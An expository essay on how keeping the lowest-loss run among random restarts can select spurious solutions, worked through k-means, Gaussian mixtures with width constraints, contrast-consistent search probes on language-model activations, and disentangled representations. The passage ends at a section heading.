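# When the lowest-loss run among random restarts is the spurious one

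## Random restarts and the habit of keeping the lowest loss

Most machine learning methods train a model by searching for settings that minimize a loss, a number that measures how badly the model fits the data by a standard the method's designers chose. (A likelihood, which many statistical methods try to maximize, is the same thing with the sign reversed.) The search often starts at a random point, so two runs on identical data can end with different models and different losses. A common remedy is to train several times from different random starting points and keep the run with the lowest loss.

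This lowest-loss rule works well when a lower loss means a result closer to what the user wants, but that is not always the case. A run can lower its loss on the data at hand through a shortcut, an easy feature that is not the property the user wants. It can also pick up a confounder, such as the camera or laboratory batch each item came from. Such a result is a spurious solution, while one that captures the wanted property is a faithful solution. If the spurious solution has the lower loss, the rule keeps it and discards the faithful one.

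### K-means and its local minima

The clustering method k-means shows the whole problem in miniature. Clustering means sorting data points into groups without any labels to go by. The user supplies the points and the number of groups, k. The algorithm, as de Amorim (2026) sets it out in *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++*, picks k of the points at random and places a centre on each. It then assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes. For points x₁, …, x_N and centres c₁, …, c_k, the loss is the sum of squared distances from each point to its nearest centre:

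loss = Σᵢ minⱼ ‖xᵢ − cⱼ‖²

Dividing by N turns this into a mean squared distance and leaves the ranking of solutions unchanged.

Neither step can raise the loss, so the procedure always stops, but it may stop at a poor local minimum, a solution that no small change improves even though a better one exists elsewhere. *The k-means-u∗ algorithm* (2017) gives an example with 36 centres. The best solution puts one centre in each cluster and has a loss of 1.458, while a typical run from random starting centres stopped at 3.873, 166% higher.

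Computing the best solution outright is rarely an option. The problem is NP-hard, so in practice nobody has a method that is both exact and fast on every large dataset. Absalom Bautista, Hrga and colleagues (2025) solved small cases exactly for *Ground truth clustering is not the optimum clustering*, and some with only a few hundred points took more than a week on one computing node. A single k-means run takes very little time by comparison, so people run it repeatedly.

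Software makes it easy to restart from random points and keep the lowest-loss run. In the documentation for *KMeans* in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, the developers note that the algorithm "falls in local minima" and suggest several restarts. The library returns the run with the lowest loss, and the user can make the results repeatable by setting a seed, a number that fixes the randomness. By default, it makes ten runs from plain random starts, but only one when it uses a more careful starting method called k-means++. NVIDIA's k-means software uses the same selection rule. Outside clustering, contrast-consistent search (CCS), a way to train a truth probe on a language model's internal activations without labels, also keeps the lowest-loss run.

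### The case for the rule

Where the loss suits the data, keeping the lowest value can decide whether clustering succeeds. Gribel and Vidal (2018) tested this in *HG-means*, using the algorithm of the same name, which recombines the centres of earlier solutions and runs k-means again from the result. They drew 50,000 points from mixtures of 20 to 200 overlapping round clouds, which minimising squared distance ought to recover, and compared HG-means with ordinary k-means restarted 500 times. The restarted version ended on average 4.87% above the best known loss. With 200 clouds in 500 dimensions, the gap was 17%, and the best of the 500 runs scored only 0.50 on the adjusted Rand index, which measures agreement between two groupings (1 means identical, about 0 means chance). The lower-loss solution from HG-means scored 0.98. Gribel and Vidal conclude that a gap as small as 5% can separate accurate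 clustering from failure.

Defenders of keeping the lowest-loss run also make a methodological argument that holds up despite the objections to the rule. A bad clustering can come from a loss that doesn't suit the task or from a search that stopped too early, and a researcher can tell which only after searching well. One who keeps a mediocre run may blame the loss for a failure of the search.

Plain restarts also help. In a benchmark by Fränti and Sieranoja that de Amorim summarises, a hundred repeats cut the share of erroneous clusters from about 15% to 6%. A few restarts were enough when clusters overlapped, but even many could fail when clusters were far apart.

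Another advantage of the rule is that it needs no labels. Monnier, Groueix and Aubry (2020) used it in *Deep Transformation-Invariant Clustering*, a method that learns to shift, stretch or recolour a typical image of each cluster to match every picture before comparing the two. They trained it 100 times on a set of handwritten digits and found that, apart from two outliers, runs with lower loss were more accurate. On a subset of only 1,000 digits, ten runs averaged 79.8% accuracy, while the lowest-loss run, which a user could have chosen without any labels, reached 90.5%.

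Some of the evidence for restarts is weaker than it looks, because it concerns consistency or the loss itself. *On time series clustering with k-means* (2024) compares single runs with the best of ten on a large archive of time-series datasets. The best-of-ten results varied far less, but none of the five average scores rose by as much as 0.01. De Amorim proposes a rule that stops restarting based on the estimated chance that another run would set a new best. On 34 real datasets, the rule needed a median of 32 runs to come within about 0.002% of the best loss observed. This is a good way to find a low loss with little compute, but De Amorim did not test whether the clusters matched the datasets' known classes.

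### Four groups of points

Suppose four equal groups of points lie exactly at (1, 3), (1, −3), (−1, 3) and (−1, −3), and the user asks for two clusters. The classes the user wants differ in the first coordinate, while the second records a nuisance variable, such as which of two cameras took the picture.

With the centres at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), every point has a squared distance of 9 to its own centre and 4 + 9 = 13 to the other. No point changes cluster, and each centre is already the mean of its points, so k-means stops at the wanted split with a mean squared distance of 9.

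With the centres at (0, 3) and (0, −3), every point lies at a squared distance of 1 from its own centre and 37 from the other. K-means therefore also stops at the nuisance split, with a mean squared distance of 1. If even one run reaches this split, the lowest-loss rule will keep it.

Two starting centres on different spots form one of six possible pairs. The two pairs that share a second coordinate, such as (1, 3) and (−1, 3), lead to the wanted split, and the other four lead to the nuisance split. A single run from a plain random start therefore reaches the wanted split one time in three. The best of ten runs is faithful only if all ten reach the wanted split, which has a probability of (1/3)¹⁰, or one in 59,049.

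K-means++, a more careful starting method, makes matters worse. It draws the first centre at random and each later one with probability proportional to its squared distance from the nearest existing centre. If the first centre lands on (1, 3), the squared distances to the other spots are 4, 36 and 40. Only the nearest spot, (−1, 3), leads to the wanted split, and it has a 4/80, or 5%, chance of being drawn. The scikit-learn version draws several candidates at each step and keeps the one that lowers the loss most, so with two candidates the chance falls to one in 400. K-means++ almost never finds the classes here because it is better at finding low losses.

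### How restarts magnify a rare failure

In the four-group example most runs fail anyway. The more troubling case is a method that usually works. Suppose that a share p of runs reaches a spurious solution, and that this solution has a lower loss than any faithful one. Runs with separate random starts on the same data are independent of each other (de Amorim gives a short proof for k-means++). The best of n runs is faithful only if every one of them misses the spurious solution, which happens with probability (1 − p)^n. The lowest-loss rule therefore returns the spurious solution with probability

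1 − (1 − p)^n

| Share of runs that are spurious (p) | 1 run | Best of 10 | Best of 50 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 40% | 92% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 65% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

At p = 0.1, someone who trains once and accepts the result has a 90% chance of a faithful solution, while someone who trains ten times and keeps the lowest loss has a 35% chance and uses ten times the computation. At p = 0.3, repeating the whole procedure would not expose the problem, since 97 of every 100 batches of ten would return a spurious solution. The steadier results in the time-series comparison therefore do not by themselves show that the results are better.

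Rules that guard against stopping too early also make users more likely to find a spurious solution. De Amorim describes one such rule, due to Corominas, that fixes the number of restarts in advance. A common setting prescribes 299 runs, so that if each run has at least a 1% chance of improving on the current best, the user will miss the improvement at most 5% of the time. When the improvement is a spurious solution, the same guarantee means the user will find it at least 95% of the time.

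The formula makes one worst-case assumption, that every spurious run has a lower loss than every faithful run. If the losses of the two kinds overlap, a faithful run can have the lowest loss even in a batch that contains a spurious one, so the true probability of selecting a spurious run is lower than the formula gives.

### Restarts can help, hurt or make no difference

Stretching the axes of the four-group example can change which split has the lower loss. With groups at (±a, ±b), the mean squared distance is b² for the wanted split and a² for the nuisance split, so the nuisance split has the lower loss when b > a.

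| Position of the groups | Loss of the wanted split | Loss of the nuisance split | Effect of the lowest-loss rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| (±3, ±1) | 1 | 9 | Bad runs have worse loss, so restarts help |
| (±1, ±1) | 1 | 1 | Faithful and spurious runs tie, so the choice is arbitrary |
| (±1, ±3) | 9 | 1 | Spurious runs have better loss, so restarts hurt |

When bad runs have higher loss than faithful ones, keeping the lowest-loss run works as long as at least one run in the batch is faithful. By the same arithmetic as in the previous table, a method that succeeds 30% of the time in a single run succeeds 97% of the time with ten restarts. Gribel and Vidal's round clouds are an example of this case.

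A tie can be hard to recognise because real groups have some scatter, which in a finite sample leaves one split with a very slightly lower loss. Keeping the lowest loss then selects that split, and with enough restarts it will do so every time on that dataset. The result looks stable, but it is an accident of sampling, and a fresh sample from the same source could just as well favour the other split.

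A user cannot tell from the losses alone whether restarts are helping or hurting. In both the first and last rows of the table, some runs end at 9 and others at 1, and a user would naturally assume that the runs at 9 got stuck. Recognizing that the runs at 9 were the ones to keep in the last row requires information beyond the loss.

A dataset can also move from one row to another. Before clustering, de Amorim divides each feature by its range, a routine step that stops features with large units from dominating. Applied to the four groups, it turns all three rectangles into the same square and produces a tie. Changing the loss can matter as much as changing the scale. Monnier and colleagues ran two variants of their method ten times each on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing pictures. The pictures and the selection rule were the same for both variants. With the k-means loss, the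 lowest-loss run had the worst accuracy of the ten, 57.4% against an average of 61.2%. With a loss based on a mixture of bell-shaped clouds (a family that also has bad local optima), the lowest-loss run had the best accuracy, 68.2% against an average of 59.6%. The k-means result is a mild failure, since ten runs are few and the lowest-loss run was close to the top on a second measure of agreement.

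### Spurious for whom?

The nuisance split describes the data accurately. The points fall into an upper and a lower half, and the gap between the halves is three times as wide as the gap between the classes. A technician checking whether the two cameras agree would want this split and would call the split by class spurious. Whether a solution is spurious depends on what it is for, and neither the data nor the loss contains that information. Gribel and Vidal are confident in better optimisation, but they accept that no single objective suits every application.

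A method without labels does not necessarily come closer to the real structure of the data than a person's categories do. *Is Unsupervised Clustering Somehow Truer?* (2024), an article in the philosophy of science, rejects the argument that clustering deserves more trust because it is less biased than classification with labels. The four groups support this, because whoever chose the units of the two coordinates also determined which split would have the lowest loss.

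Jeon, Aupetit and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring the Validity of Clustering Validation Datasets* that class labels may not match the true clusters, although researchers routinely treat them as the same. Absalom Bautista and colleagues compared the labels of 24 datasets with the exact best k-means solution. The two agreed perfectly on an artificial dataset of two well-separated clouds and fairly well on the iris flower measurements, where the adjusted Rand index was 0.73. On the Haberman data, which record whether patients survived after breast cancer surgery, the index was 0.00, and grouping the patients by survival gave a loss 74% higher than the optimum. On heart disease records, the index was 0.03, and grouping by label gave a loss 70% higher than the optimum.

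The lowest-loss k-means solution on the Haberman data is useless to a doctor who wants to know who will survive, even if the groups it describes are real. In the case of the four groups, the wanted split was a local minimum, so some runs reached it and a better selection rule could have kept one of them. Absalom Bautista and colleagues did not examine whether the survival grouping is also a local minimum. If it is not, k-means will never stop there, and no rule for choosing among restarts can recover it.

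## Theory: what the best loss can and cannot guarantee

K-means always has a lowest possible loss, even when the grouping that achieves it is wrong. The closely related Gaussian mixture model may have no lowest loss. Statisticians have known this since the 1950s, and their attempts to deal with it show fairly precisely what a good loss guarantees and when.

### What maximum likelihood promises

A Gaussian mixture treats data as draws from several bell-shaped clouds, called components. In one dimension, component g has a centre μ_g, a standard deviation σ_g that sets its width, and a weight π_g, the share of points that come from it. The density of the whole mixture at a point x is

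p(x) = Σ_g π_g φ(x; μ_g, σ_g)

where φ is the normal density and the weights add up to 1. The log-likelihood of a sample is the sum of log p(xᵢ) over its points.

The usual way to fit the model is the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, a softer version of k-means. EM computes the probability that each point came from each component, re-estimates every component from the points weighted by those probabilities, and repeats. Like k-means, it can stop at a local optimum, so people restart it and keep the run with the highest likelihood.

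A short argument supports that choice. Suppose the data really come from a mixture with parameters θ*. For any other parameters θ, the expected log-likelihood per point falls short of the true one by

E[log p(x; θ*)] − E[log p(x; θ)] = KL(θ*, θ) ≥ 0

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only when they are identical. So with unlimited data and the right model, no solution has a lower loss than the truth. Jin and colleagues start from the same fact in their 2016 study of these mixtures. The guarantee can fail in a finite sample, where the average over the points is not the expectation. It also doesn't identify the truth when different solutions describe the data equally well.

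### A likelihood without a maximum

A standard example of the finite-sample failure is a mixture of two normal components with free widths. If one component is centred exactly on a data point and its width shrinks towards zero, the density at that point grows without limit. The other component still covers the remaining points, so the likelihood of the whole sample also goes to infinity. The Encyclopedia of Statistical Sciences (2006) gives this example and credits it to Kiefer and Wolfowitz's *Consistency of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator* (1956), which is mainly about when maximum likelihood does converge to the truth.

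For example, suppose 100 points are drawn from a standard normal distribution and one of them lies at 0. A mixture could give the true distribution weight 0.99 and add a normal component centred on 0, with weight 0.01 and standard deviation 10⁻⁶. The density at 0 then rises by a factor of about 10,000, which adds 9.2 to the log-likelihood. The density at each of the other 99 points falls by 1%, which subtracts 1.0 in total. The mixture's log-likelihood is therefore about 8.2 higher than the true distribution's. Narrowing the component to 10⁻⁹ raises this difference to 15.1, and each further thousandfold narrowing adds another 6.9.

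The component describes one point and nothing else about the population. A search can end up there without landing exactly on a data point. *A data driven equivariant approach to constrained Gaussian mixture modeling* (Rocci, Gattone and Di Mari, 2016) cites a result by Biernacki and Chrétien that EM, once near such a solution, moves into it extremely fast. In several dimensions, the likelihood can diverge when a component becomes thin in only one direction, like a sheet of paper. A flat sheet can pass through any two points in the plane, any three in space and any ten in ten dimensions, so the number of possible degenerate solutions grows quickly with the number of dimensions.

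Rocci and colleagues also cite Kiefer's 1978 proof that one of the local maxima converges to the true parameters as the sample grows. This maximum doesn't have the highest likelihood, because the likelihood is unbounded. Someone who restarts EM has to find it among many other local maxima.

### Spurious maxima with a finite likelihood

Software can rule out infinite likelihoods by setting a minimum component width. But a solution with a component that fits only two or three neighbouring points can still have a finite likelihood higher than that of the true parameters.

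If two points near 0 in the same sample of 100 lie 0.001 apart, adding a component centred between them, with weight 0.02 and standard deviation 0.0005, raises the density at each point about 25-fold. This adds 6.5 to the log-likelihood, while the other 98 points lose 2.0 in total, so the net gain is about 4.5. A pair further from the centre gains even more, because its points have a lower density under the normal distribution. Such pairs are common, since the sample has 4,950 pairs of points and on average about three of them lie within 0.001 of each other.

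A simulated dataset from a textbook by McLachlan and Peel behaves this way. It has 100 points from two equally common normal components with centres at 0 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1. Andries, Croes and colleagues searched it for local maxima in *Likelihood estimation of finite mixtures*. The highest they list has a log-likelihood of −163.9 and fits one component, with weight 0.02 and standard deviation 0.0004, to about two points. The fourth-highest has two components of ordinary width and reaches only −170.2, while a single normal distribution reaches −171.3. Compared with the single normal, fitting a component to two points that happen to lie close together raises the log-likelihood by about seven units, while the best of the ordinary-looking two-component fits listed raises it by about one.

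More data can reverse the ranking of local maxima by likelihood. *Application of general finite mixture models to reliability data using likelihood estimation*, by Andries, Croes and colleagues, describes a simulation of 50 points from a mixture with centres at 0 and 3. Another 70 points from the same mixture were then added. The table gives the log-likelihood of three kinds of local maximum.

| Sample | One component fits a point or two | Both components look ordinary but are wrong | Closest to the truth |
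|---|---|---|---|
| 50 points | −85.1 | −88.4 | −88.6 |
| 120 points | −202.6 | −202.1 | −200.9 |

Keeping the run with the highest likelihood returns a component with a standard deviation of 0.002 and a weight of 0.04 when there are 50 points, but returns the right answer when there are 120.

The closest pair in a sample of n points from a standard normal distribution lies about 3.5/n² apart. By a rough calculation, giving that pair its own component raises the log-likelihood by 2 log(0.68n) − 2, which is 6.5 for 100 points and 11 for 1,000. Describing two real clouds instead of one gains a fixed amount per point, so the total gain grows in proportion to n. With only two components, the fit that describes both clouds must therefore have the higher likelihood once n is large enough. If the clouds overlap heavily, the gain per point is tiny and n must be much larger.

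Statisticians disagree about what to do before the crossover. McLachlan and Peel recommend inspecting the local maxima and discarding those with suspiciously small or narrow components. Andries and colleagues call this dangerous and highly subjective. Their sample of 50 supports the objection, because discarding the narrow solutions and keeping the highest remaining likelihood selects an ordinary-looking wrong solution, with a log-likelihood of −88.4, over the right one at −88.6. Andries and colleagues suggest treating a spurious winner as a sign that the sample is too small to support any of the solutions.

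They applied this test to two sets of failure times from electronics. For 125 resistors, the best solution had ordinary components and a log-likelihood of −66.1, well above the first spurious one at −72.5, so they accepted it. For 68 interconnects, the best solution gave 3% of the weight, or two devices, to an extremely narrow component. They declined to pick either of two reasonable-looking solutions ranked lower, because the choice would change the predicted failure rates. This diagnosis is sensible but offers little help to an engineer who can't test more devices.

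Even the intended maximum can be inaccurate in a small sample. Langevin (2026), in *Bias-Reduced Estimation of Finite Mixtures*, shows that maximum likelihood can give substantially biased estimates of every parameter in a mixture. The bias comes from outliers and grows as the components overlap more.

### When a wider search gives a worse test

The problem can also occur when the likelihood is bounded. Seidel and Ševčíková (2004), in *Types of Likelihood Maxima in Mixture Models*, studied mixtures of two exponential distributions, a common model for waiting times. The likelihood of this model is bounded as long as no observation is exactly zero. The model is also identifiable, meaning that if the two components differ, the distribution determines them up to swapping their labels.

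One example uses 200 points drawn from a single exponential distribution with mean 1. The three smallest values were all below 0.001, while the fourth was 0.009. When EM started from the smallest and largest observations, it ended with one component of mean 0.0004 and weight 0.013 that covered just those three points. The log-likelihood was 5.2 higher than that of a single exponential, because it rose by 7.9 on the three points and fell by 2.6 on the other 197. When EM started from two values near the sample mean, it settled on the correct single exponential, so choosing the run with the higher likelihood selects the wrong fit.

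They then measured how this affects a test of whether a sample comes from one population or two. The test compares the best two-component likelihood with the one-component likelihood and reports two populations when the difference is large enough. In most of the settings they simulated, a single start near the mean gave the test the most power, meaning the best chance of detecting two populations when there were two. A search from 64 starting points gave less power, often considerably less.

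A thorough search can reduce the test's power because it also finds high likelihoods in samples from a single population. To keep false alarms at the chosen rate, the tester must require a larger difference in likelihood, and the test then misses some real second populations. Removing a few of the smallest observations could restore much of the lost power, which supports this explanation. However, keeping the better of two runs worked best in small samples where a tenth of the points came from a component whose mean was at least 20 times smaller than the other's.

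### Limiting the widths

Most remedies change the loss or the set of allowed solutions. An influential one goes back to Hathaway, who in 1985 limited how much the widths of the components could differ. García-Escudero, Gordaliza and colleagues (2014), in *Avoiding spurious local maximizers in mixture modeling*, use a version that works in any number of dimensions. Each component has a scatter matrix Σ_g, which describes the shape of its cloud, and the eigenvalues of that matrix are the variances along the cloud's main axes. The constraint compares the largest and smallest of these variances across all components:

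(largest eigenvalue of any Σ_g) / (smallest eigenvalue of any Σ_g) ≤ c

With c = 1, every component is round and equally wide. With c = 100, no axis can be more than ten times as long as any other, since lengths are square roots of variances. In the earlier example, the component that fitted two points had a standard deviation 2,000 times smaller than its neighbour's. That is a variance ratio of four million, so any moderate c excludes it.

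García-Escudero and colleagues prove that the constrained problem has a best solution for any fixed c, provided that the data have finite variance and occupy more distinct points than there are components. They also prove that if the best solution for the population is unique, the best solution for a sample converges to it as the sample grows. When the data come from a normal mixture and c is large enough to allow the true shapes, that limit is the true mixture.

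Their simulations show the constraint's practical effect. They drew 100 points from a two-component mixture in the plane, with a true eigenvalue ratio of 6, and in some versions added measurements of pure noise. They ran their version of EM from 1,000 random starts at each setting. The table counts the runs that ended close to the true mixture and those that ended far from it with a higher likelihood than the true mixture's.

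| Dimensions | Limit c | Close to the truth | Far from the truth, higher likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 993 | 0 |
| 2 | 10¹⁰ | 534 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 991 | 0 |
| 6 | 10¹⁰ | 19 | 10 |
| 10 | 6 | 984 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | 3 | 0 |
| 10 | 10¹⁰ | 1 | 53 |

In ten dimensions, with the same data and algorithm, restarts can be unnecessary, useful or harmful depending only on c. At c = 6, a single run nearly always succeeds. At c = 100, a single run nearly always fails, but no wrong solution has a higher likelihood than the truth, so a user who restarts about a thousand times will probably find a good solution and keep it. At c = 10¹⁰, which is almost no limit, 5.3% of runs end at a spurious solution with a higher likelihood than the truth. The chance that the best of n runs is spurious is then 1 − (1 − 0.053)ⁿ, or about 42% for ten runs and 93% for 50.

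García-Escudero and colleagues also tested the method on a well-known real dataset, looking for two subgroups among 50 iris flowers of one species, each with four measurements. McLachlan and Peel had carefully inspected the solutions and chosen one as the most sensible. With almost no limit on the widths, 50,000 starts led to 787 different local maxima with a higher likelihood than that solution. With c anywhere from 4 to 1,000, the constrained method returned essentially the solution McLachlan and Peel had chosen.

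### Who chooses the constant?

A drawback is that the user has to choose c. If c is too small, the constraint can exclude the truth, and if it is too large, the spurious solutions return. Rocci and colleagues report proofs that the limit can loosen at a suitable rate as the sample grows without preventing convergence. But the rate does not determine which value to use for 50 flowers, and they describe the choice for finite samples as an open issue.

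The choice of c hardly mattered for the irises, but it did for a dataset of 82 galaxy velocities. McLachlan and Peel had fitted six components, two of them very narrow and each with 2% of the weight. García-Escudero and colleagues refitted the data with c at 4, 25, 100 and 200. One of the narrow components appeared every time, which is a reason to take it seriously. The other appeared only at 100 and 200. Whether it is a real group of galaxies or an accident depends on how much the widths of real groups can differ, which the likelihood does not determine.

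Rescaling one variable also changes the eigenvalues, so the same c can allow a solution in one set of units and exclude it in another. García-Escudero and colleagues advise standardizing the variables when their scales differ a lot, but as the four groups of points showed, rescaling can itself change which split has the lowest loss. Rocci and colleagues avoid the dependence on units by pulling every scatter matrix towards a reference matrix that changes along with the units. The user must then choose the reference matrix and the strength of the pull, and Rocci and colleagues propose ways to set both from the data.

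Rocci and colleagues also describe a check by Seo and Kim that leaves the widths unconstrained. It removes the k observations that contribute most to the likelihood and compares the local maxima on the rest. This directly targets spurious components, which owe their whole advantage to a few points, but it requires choosing k instead of c.

No choice of c helps against a confounder. Coretto and Hennig (2024), in *Consistency for Constrained Maximum Likelihood Estimation and Clustering*, extend the convergence proofs to data that do not follow the assumed model. They show that if the population consists of sufficiently well-separated groups, and the user asks for as many components as there are groups, the fitted components will match the groups when the sample is large enough. This strongly supports keeping the highest-likelihood fit when those groups are the wanted classes.

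If we fit two round components of equal width to the earlier four groups at (±1, ±3), with a little scatter, the camera split has a higher likelihood than the class split. A consistent method will therefore converge to the camera split, and a larger sample makes that outcome more certain. More data protects against coincidences between points, but not against a confounder, because a confounder is a real feature of the population.

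### Why restarts are necessary at all

Jin and colleagues show why running EM once and accepting the result is also risky. They remove every difficulty discussed so far by assuming unlimited data, the correct model, equal weights, well-separated components and widths fixed at their true value. The true centres then have the highest likelihood, and no degenerate solutions exist. Srebro had conjectured that every local maximum in this setting would be as good as the best one.

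Jin and colleagues disproved this with three components on a line. Two of the true centres lie a distance d apart, and the third is much further away. They considered a fit with one centre midway between the two neighbours and the other two centres both on the distant third. One of those two is redundant, but moving it slightly towards the close pair does not raise the likelihood, because almost no points lie in between. They proved that a local maximum lies close to this arrangement.

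At this local maximum, two-thirds of the points lie about d/2 from the nearest fitted centre, which lowers the average log-likelihood per point by roughly d²/12, or about 8 when d = 10. Because d can be arbitrarily large, provided the third centre moves away as well, the local maximum can have an arbitrarily lower log-likelihood than the true centres.

They also prove that when EM starts from M randomly chosen data points, one for each component, it reaches one of these bad solutions with probability at least 1 − e^(−cM), where c is a fixed positive constant (unrelated to the limit on widths). The number of restarts a user needs therefore grows exponentially with M.

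If M starting centres are drawn at random from M equally common groups, the probability that each group receives exactly one is M!/M^M, which is 22% for three groups and 0.04% for ten. EM can recover from some uneven starts, so these figures illustrate the difficulty of random initialisation but don't measure EM's success rate.

Here a poor likelihood reliably indicates a poor solution, and keeping the run with the highest likelihood is right, as it was in the simulation with c = 100.

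### Ties in contrast-consistent search

In the mixture examples, spurious and faithful solutions have different likelihoods, even if the spurious one's is higher. With some losses, both solutions have exactly the same loss value.

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), due to Burns and colleagues, is a case with a short proof. CCS turns each yes/no question qᵢ, such as whether cats are mammals, into two texts, xᵢ⁺, which answers yes, and xᵢ⁻, which answers no. The researcher runs a language model on both and records its internal activations. Normalization removes the average difference between the activations for the yes texts and those for the no texts. A probe then turns each set of activations into a number between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the text is true.

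No one tells the probe which answers are correct. Its loss, as Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, write it, is

L = Σᵢ { [p(xᵢ⁺) − (1 − p(xᵢ⁻))]² + min(p(xᵢ⁺), p(xᵢ⁻))² }

The first term, called consistency, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its denial. The second, called confidence, is meant to stop the probe from outputting 0.5 for every input. A few possible outputs for one question show how the terms work.

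| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency | Confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |

The difficulty is that a confident yes and a confident no both have zero loss, whichever is correct (top two rows). The loss is a sum with a separate term for each question, and no term connects the answers to different questions.

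Farquhar and colleagues prove that any feature h that assigns 0 or 1 to each question gives a probe with the lowest possible loss. The feature could be the true answer, or whether the question has an even number of letters. Define the probe by p(xᵢ⁺) = h(qᵢ) and p(xᵢ⁻) = 1 − h(qᵢ). The consistency term is then [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0, and the confidence term is min(h, 1 − h)² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is always 0. The total loss is zero, which is the minimum because a sum of squares cannot be negative. The probe's answer to each question is h(qᵢ). With 100 questions there are 2¹⁰⁰ such features, more than 10³⁰, and only one of them gives the correct answer to every question.

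A possible reply is that real probes never reach zero loss. They pass their output through a sigmoid, a function whose values lie strictly between 0 and 1, so perhaps the truth comes closer to zero than other features do. Farquhar and colleagues' second theorem deals with imperfect probes. Take any probe p, and let f_p(qᵢ) be its yes/no answer to each question. Choose any other set of answers g. Wherever f_p and g agree, leave the outputs alone. Wherever they disagree, replace both outputs by 1 minus their value, so that (0.9, 0.2) becomes (0.1, 0.8). The new probe gives exactly the answers g and has the same loss as the old one. In their notation, where a ⊕ b = (1 − a)b + (1 − b)a, the new probe is

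p′ = p ⊕ (f_p ⊕ g)

The theorem holds for a corrected version of the loss. The original is biased towards low outputs. Its confidence term is 0.04 for (0.9, 0.2) but 0.01 for (0.1, 0.8), and the last two rows of the table show the same bias. Farquhar and colleagues see no justification for this, and their version treats high and low outputs alike. The correction matters for the exact tie, but the bias is unrelated to truth, so the original loss is no better at picking out correct answers than the corrected one.

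Both theorems concern probes in general, but CCS uses a simple probe that applies a sigmoid to a weighted sum of the activations, so it cannot express every feature. For example, if the activations contain no usable information about how many letters a question has, no choice of weights will recover that number. The original argument for CCS was that few features other than truth would have the required consistency. Given these proofs, defending CCS requires arguing that few other features are easy to read from the activations, which is a claim about a particular language model rather than the loss.

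There is some reason to doubt that claim. If the normalized activations for the two texts of each pair are exact opposites and the probe has no constant term, its two outputs add up to 1 for every choice of weights, because a sigmoid satisfies σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z). The consistency term is then zero in every direction, and scaling up the weights drives the confidence term towards zero too, as long as no weighted sum is exactly zero. Directions along which the activations vary a lot need smaller weights to bring the confidence term close to zero. Real activations are not exact opposites, so this is only an idealization, but it suggests that training may favour prominent features. Farquhar and colleagues later tested that possibility with planted distractors.

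### Ties between disentangled and entangled models

Ties also arise in methods that try to learn what varies in a set of images. Suppose each image shows an object whose size and brightness vary independently. A disentangled representation has one number that tracks size and another that tracks brightness. In an entangled representation, changing the size alone changes both numbers. Many methods look for disentangled representations using only unlabeled images.

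*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) proves that the pictures alone cannot determine which representation is right. Let z = (z₁, …, z_d) be d ≥ 2 independent hidden factors with a joint density. Then there are infinitely many one-to-one transformations f for which f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, but each transformed factor depends on every original factor almost everywhere.

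The normal distribution gives the simplest example. If z₁ and z₂ are independent standard normal variables, define

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

Both new variables have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so they too are independent standard normal variables, but each mixes size with brightness. A model that generates pictures from z can be changed to generate them from u by adding a first step that undoes the rotation. The two models generate the same pictures with the same probabilities, so they have the same likelihood on any dataset, however large.

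The result also holds when the factors lack the special symmetry of the normal distribution. If the factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, we can convert each to a standard normal variable, rotate as before, and convert back. Starting from (0.5, 0.5), raising the first factor to 0.84 while leaving the second alone moves both transformed factors from 0.5 to 0.76.

Locatello and colleagues conclude that, without further assumptions, a method that finds the disentangled version of one model must be entangled with respect to an equivalent model, and no observation can reveal which of the two produced the data. The theorem covers arbitrary models with independent factors, so a suitable method may still succeed in practice if real images have structure it can exploit. Actual training losses also include penalties and approximations, and one of the equivalent models may be easier for a given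 network to represent, so the losses of two trained models need not be exactly equal. Any advantage for the disentangled model then comes from the choice of loss and network and from how well they suit the data.

Added assumptions sometimes break the tie. In linear independent component analysis, the observed signals are weighted sums of hidden ones, as when several microphones pick up several voices. Locatello and colleagues cite Comon's 1994 proof that the hidden signals are then identifiable, provided they aren't normally distributed. That exception is needed because the rotation above is itself a weighted sum, so assuming linear mixing doesn't rule it out. If the mixing can be any nonlinear function, the hidden signals are generally not identifiable.

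Even when a model is identifiable, its lowest-loss solution can be spurious. The exponential mixtures that Seidel and Ševčíková studied were identifiable, yet the highest likelihood in a finite sample could still come from fitting three observations that happened to lie close together. Such coincidences matter less as the data grow, but more data cannot break an exact tie, because the tied solutions make the same predictions for every possible observation.

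### From possible solutions to trained ones

Farquhar and colleagues note that their theorems prove that a rival optimum exists, not that training reaches it. Which probe CCS learns depends on its inductive biases, meaning everything besides the loss that makes some solutions more likely than others, such as the wording of the prompt, the optimization algorithm and the choice of language model. These biases could happen to favour the truth. The theorems refute only the argument that a probe with a low CCS loss must have found the truth because the loss describes how truth behaves.

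Jin and colleagues' second result, unlike their first, describes an algorithm's path from its random starting points to where it stops. Few methods are simple enough to analyze this way. Locatello and colleagues instead ran experiments, training more than 12,000 models.

The existence proofs for CCS and for disentanglement do not establish what share of runs end in a spurious solution, which could be anywhere from none to all. They also do not establish how the losses of those runs compare with the losses of faithful ones.

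## Repeated runs of one truth probe

Several groups have trained contrast-consistent search (CCS) probes repeatedly on the same activations. On some datasets, the results depended heavily on the random seed.

### The method step by step

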